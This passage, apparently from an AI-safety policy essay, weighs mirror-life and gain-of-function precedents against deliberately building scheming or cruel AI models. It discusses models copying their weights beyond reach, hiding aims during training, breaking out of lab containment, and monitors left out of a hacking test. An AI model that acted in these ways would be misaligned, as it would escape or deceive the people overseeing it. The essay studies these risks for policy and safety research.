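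Adamala and colleagues propose stopping before the final step of making a mirror organism. They want nobody to produce a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but they want no new restrictions on ordinary work with mirror molecules. Researchers could still learn about the organism's dangers without making it, by testing how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules.

Some scientists think the alarm over mirror organisms is excessive. According to AAI (2025), the chemist David Perrin replied that the article exaggerated the danger and neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the range of available drugs. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, calls mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science" in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Zhu and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature.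 Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reports that the biochemist Sven Klussmann also warned against restricting research too early. John H. Evans and four colleagues want a series of decision points instead of a ban, according to *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* in Issues in Science and Technology (2025).

Zhu and Klussmann are mostly defending early research, much of which Adamala and colleagues would allow, so the two sides are closer than they appear. Perrin's objection is more fundamental, because if immune systems could handle mirror bacteria, much of the case against building them would disappear. But researchers can investigate this without building mirror bacteria, so the objection isn't a reason to build them now.

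### Applying the same reasons to AI

Adamala and colleagues gave four main reasons that also apply to AI: the harm could be permanent, the organism might escape containment, others could copy the method, and safer work would bring most of the benefits.

Most AI accidents so far have been reversible, because laboratories could shut the models down. But if a model copied its weights to computers nobody could find, the harm might be permanent. Laboratories should consider not running an experiment at all if the model involved could plausibly do this and then cause a catastrophe.

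Whether a model can defeat its containment depends on both the model and the laboratory. A practical test is to have an ordinary model of about the same ability attack the barriers first. If it gets out, the laboratory shouldn't put a deliberately hostile model behind them. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the barriers would hold, because a hostile model might try harder. This reason for ruling out an experiment can stop applying over time, since a laboratory that can't contain the newest model may be able to contain one from two years earlier.

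If the findings are the hazard, containment hardly helps once researchers share them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though no single strain had all of them. The experiment mostly added information about the combination.

For AI, suppose researchers look for the cheapest way to teach a small public model to help someone build a biological weapon. If they succeed, nobody can fix the copies already downloaded, so the recipe would probably help attackers more than defenders. The same experiment is much easier to justify before a model's release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. The worst-case fine-tune of gpt-oss was therefore a sensible experiment to run before release, but a public contest to repeat it afterwards would not have been sensible.

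The last reason is the simplest. A safer substitute that works equally well rules out the riskier experiment, however good the containment is.

No Blue Sky also asks whether the danger would exist without the experiment. In the break-even formula, this is the chance that the danger is real. If that chance drops from 5% to one in 10,000 and the other invented numbers stay the same, the acceptable failure rate drops from one in 200 to one in 100,000. For mirror bacteria, the chance is close to zero unless somebody builds them, so almost no failure rate would be low enough.

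### Should anyone build the large scheming model?

The large scheming model passes the No Blue Sky test better than mirror bacteria do, because ordinary training might produce one by accident, and developers would then badly need to know how to detect it.

It does poorly on the other questions. The best barriers anyone has described still had holes when OpenAI's own models attacked them, and researchers still have more to learn from small models. So nobody should build a schemer from today's most capable models.

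This is closer to Asilomar's delay than to the case against mirror life, and a laboratory could state in advance the conditions for ending it. Models at least as capable as the proposed schemer should have repeatedly failed to break out, experiments with small models should have left a specific and important question open, and an outside body should agree. In the meantime, researchers could build a schemer from an older model that their facility can reliably contain.

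Researchers testing whether a model can hide an aim during training have more reason to abstain from some versions of the experiment than from others. They can give the model a harmless aim, such as telling users that it hates them. Giving a highly capable model a real aim of killing people would make an escape far worse and teach them little more. Models might hide murderous aims differently from rude ones, but researchers should check this on a model too weak to act on the aim.

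### The dispute over training models for cruelty

A more extreme proposal, discussed on an online forum, is to train a model to be sadistic so that researchers can test methods for preventing s-risks, which are outcomes involving suffering on an enormous scale.

One participant defended building ordinary misaligned models but not cruel ones, arguing that developers will get misaligned AI by default but not AI that wants people to suffer. The participant thought the small risk of escape was worth taking only for the ordinary misaligned models, even if both kinds were equally likely to escape. By comparison, creating new pathogens in virology is a bad idea because they probably won't appear otherwise, but it would make sense if giant companies were already creating deadly pathogens and putting them in the water supply.

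Another participant didn't see much difference, since making a model better at any particular bad thing is a central example of gain-of-function research. That is the right category, but experiments within it can have very different benefits. The first participant had in effect reinvented No Blue Sky.

The claim that cruelty won't arise by default is not entirely true, because emergent misalignment has made models give cruel answers when nobody asked for cruelty. A malicious person could also train a cruel model on purpose. Both are good reasons to study cruel behaviour, but small models are enough for that. Training a highly capable model to want suffering is probably the clearest example of an experiment that AI safety researchers should not run.

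| | Contagious H5N1 | Mirror bacteria | Large scheming model | Highly capable cruel model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the danger arise without the experiment? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes | Unlikely, except through misuse |
| Could the harm be permanent? | Yes, for those who die | Yes, across ecosystems | Yes, if copies spread | Yes, and it could be worse |
| Could the subject defeat its containment? | Through an accident | Yes | Yes, at present | Yes, at present |
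| Could others misuse the method? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have a strong model | Yes, if they have a strong model |
| Is there a safer substitute? | For some benefits | For nearly all benefits | For many questions | For nearly all questions |
| Reasonable choice now | Disputed | Abstention | Delay, with stated conditions | Abstention |

### Good containment may encourage bad experiments

Zoppè (2022), in *High-level biocontainment laboratories*, argues that the "perception of safety" has encouraged experiments that could be extremely dangerous, including gain-of-function work. On this view, graded containment makes experiments safer, but it also encourages researchers to run ones they would otherwise have considered reckless.

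Zoppè reports that running a BSL-4 laboratory can easily cost $10 million a year, and an institution that pays this much has a reason to find work for it. As more laboratories take up the same work, the total chance of an accident grows, which was already a worry about the H5N1 experiments in 2012. If containment makes each experiment ten times safer but laboratories then run 15 times as many, the total risk rises by half.

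Zoppè's article is an opinion piece, and it is hard to know which experiments would have happened without high-containment laboratories, though some would probably have gone ahead in worse conditions. The scientists at Asilomar also meant partly to encourage research, and wanted containment good enough for most of the paused work to resume.

Trust in one barrier can make others seem unnecessary, and this may have happened in AI. Before July, OpenAI left its usual monitors out of a hacking test that was supposed to run in sealed sandboxes.

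The objection is a good reason to require researchers to show that an experiment is needed before discussing which containment level it requires. An approval body could also limit the total number of high-risk runs each year, so that making individual experiments safer doesn't lead to more danger overall. Any such scheme should also list experiments that no level permits. Without that list, the top level of a scheme like the illustrative ladder could easily be used to justify any experiment.

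### If careful groups abstain, careless ones may not

Refusing to run an experiment prevents it only if everyone else refuses too. If responsible laboratories refuse, the work may be left to those with the worst containment, and the responsible laboratories will lack the knowledge they would need to respond.

Mirror life shows that collectively refraining from research can work. Think Global Health reports that, to its contributors' knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it wouldn't pose severe risks, as quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and the 2026 US policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

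Mirror life was a relatively easy case because nobody can build it yet, getting there would take large investments, and no company depends on it. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes this as a rare chance to stop a global threat before it emerges. Stopping people from using an ability they already have is much harder.

By this standard, refusing to make the small misaligned model or to fine-tune weights that are already public would achieve little. Thousands of people can do both, so if careful researchers stopped, the main effect would be that defenders knew less. Abstention could achieve more for the large scheming model, because only a few companies have models that strong. An agreement among them could hold for a while, though open-weight models are only some months behind the best public ones.

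The argument that someone else will run the experiment anyway is also weaker than it first seems. If a careless laboratory will run it regardless, a careful laboratory that runs it too adds a second chance of an accident. The added risk is worth taking only if the careful laboratory's results would persuade the careless one to stop or help protect people from what it creates, and the argument does not show that they would do either.

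### Is frontier training such an experiment?

Training the next frontier model could count as a hazardous experiment. Developers create abilities they can't fully predict, in a model whose aims they can't reliably check, behind barriers that have already failed. The model could become dangerous without anyone intending it, as happened when researchers discovered emergent misalignment.

Biosecurity policy offers a way to decide. Epstein explains that the advisory board's 2016 definition depended on the pathogen researchers could reasonably expect to produce, not on the one they started with. Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's results in advance. Epstein replies that the alternative is to finish an experiment before finding out whether anyone should have done it. Under a similar rule for AI, a training run would count if its developer could reasonably expect it to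 produce a model with highly dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Astra would probably have counted by August 2026, given the early evidence about its hacking ability.

Calls to stop such training aren't new. In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. It proposed a moratorium rather than abstention. Thousands of people signed it, but the leading developers did not pause.

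There are good arguments against a general pause. A pause limited to one country or a few companies could hand the lead to their competitors. Unlike mirror bacteria, frontier models also have large benefits, including help with safety research, that nobody knows how to get entirely from safer substitutes. Stopping training also does nothing about the dangerous models that already exist.

These arguments are stronger against a permanent stop, or one that covers only some developers, than against a moratorium on the most dangerous training runs. Such a moratorium could end for a developer once models as capable as the one it plans to train have repeatedly failed to break out of its training environment. It would need enforcement in several countries, which nobody has arranged. The training is still dangerous without an agreement, just as a gain-of-function experiment is still dangerous when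 a rival lab is careless.

Treating deliberately built schemers very differently from accidental ones would also be hard to justify. If a company won't build a scheming model because its containment might fail, it should worry about an ordinary training run that could produce an equally capable schemer by accident. The accidental schemer could be more dangerous, because nobody would know it was scheming and the company might give it access to company code and staff.
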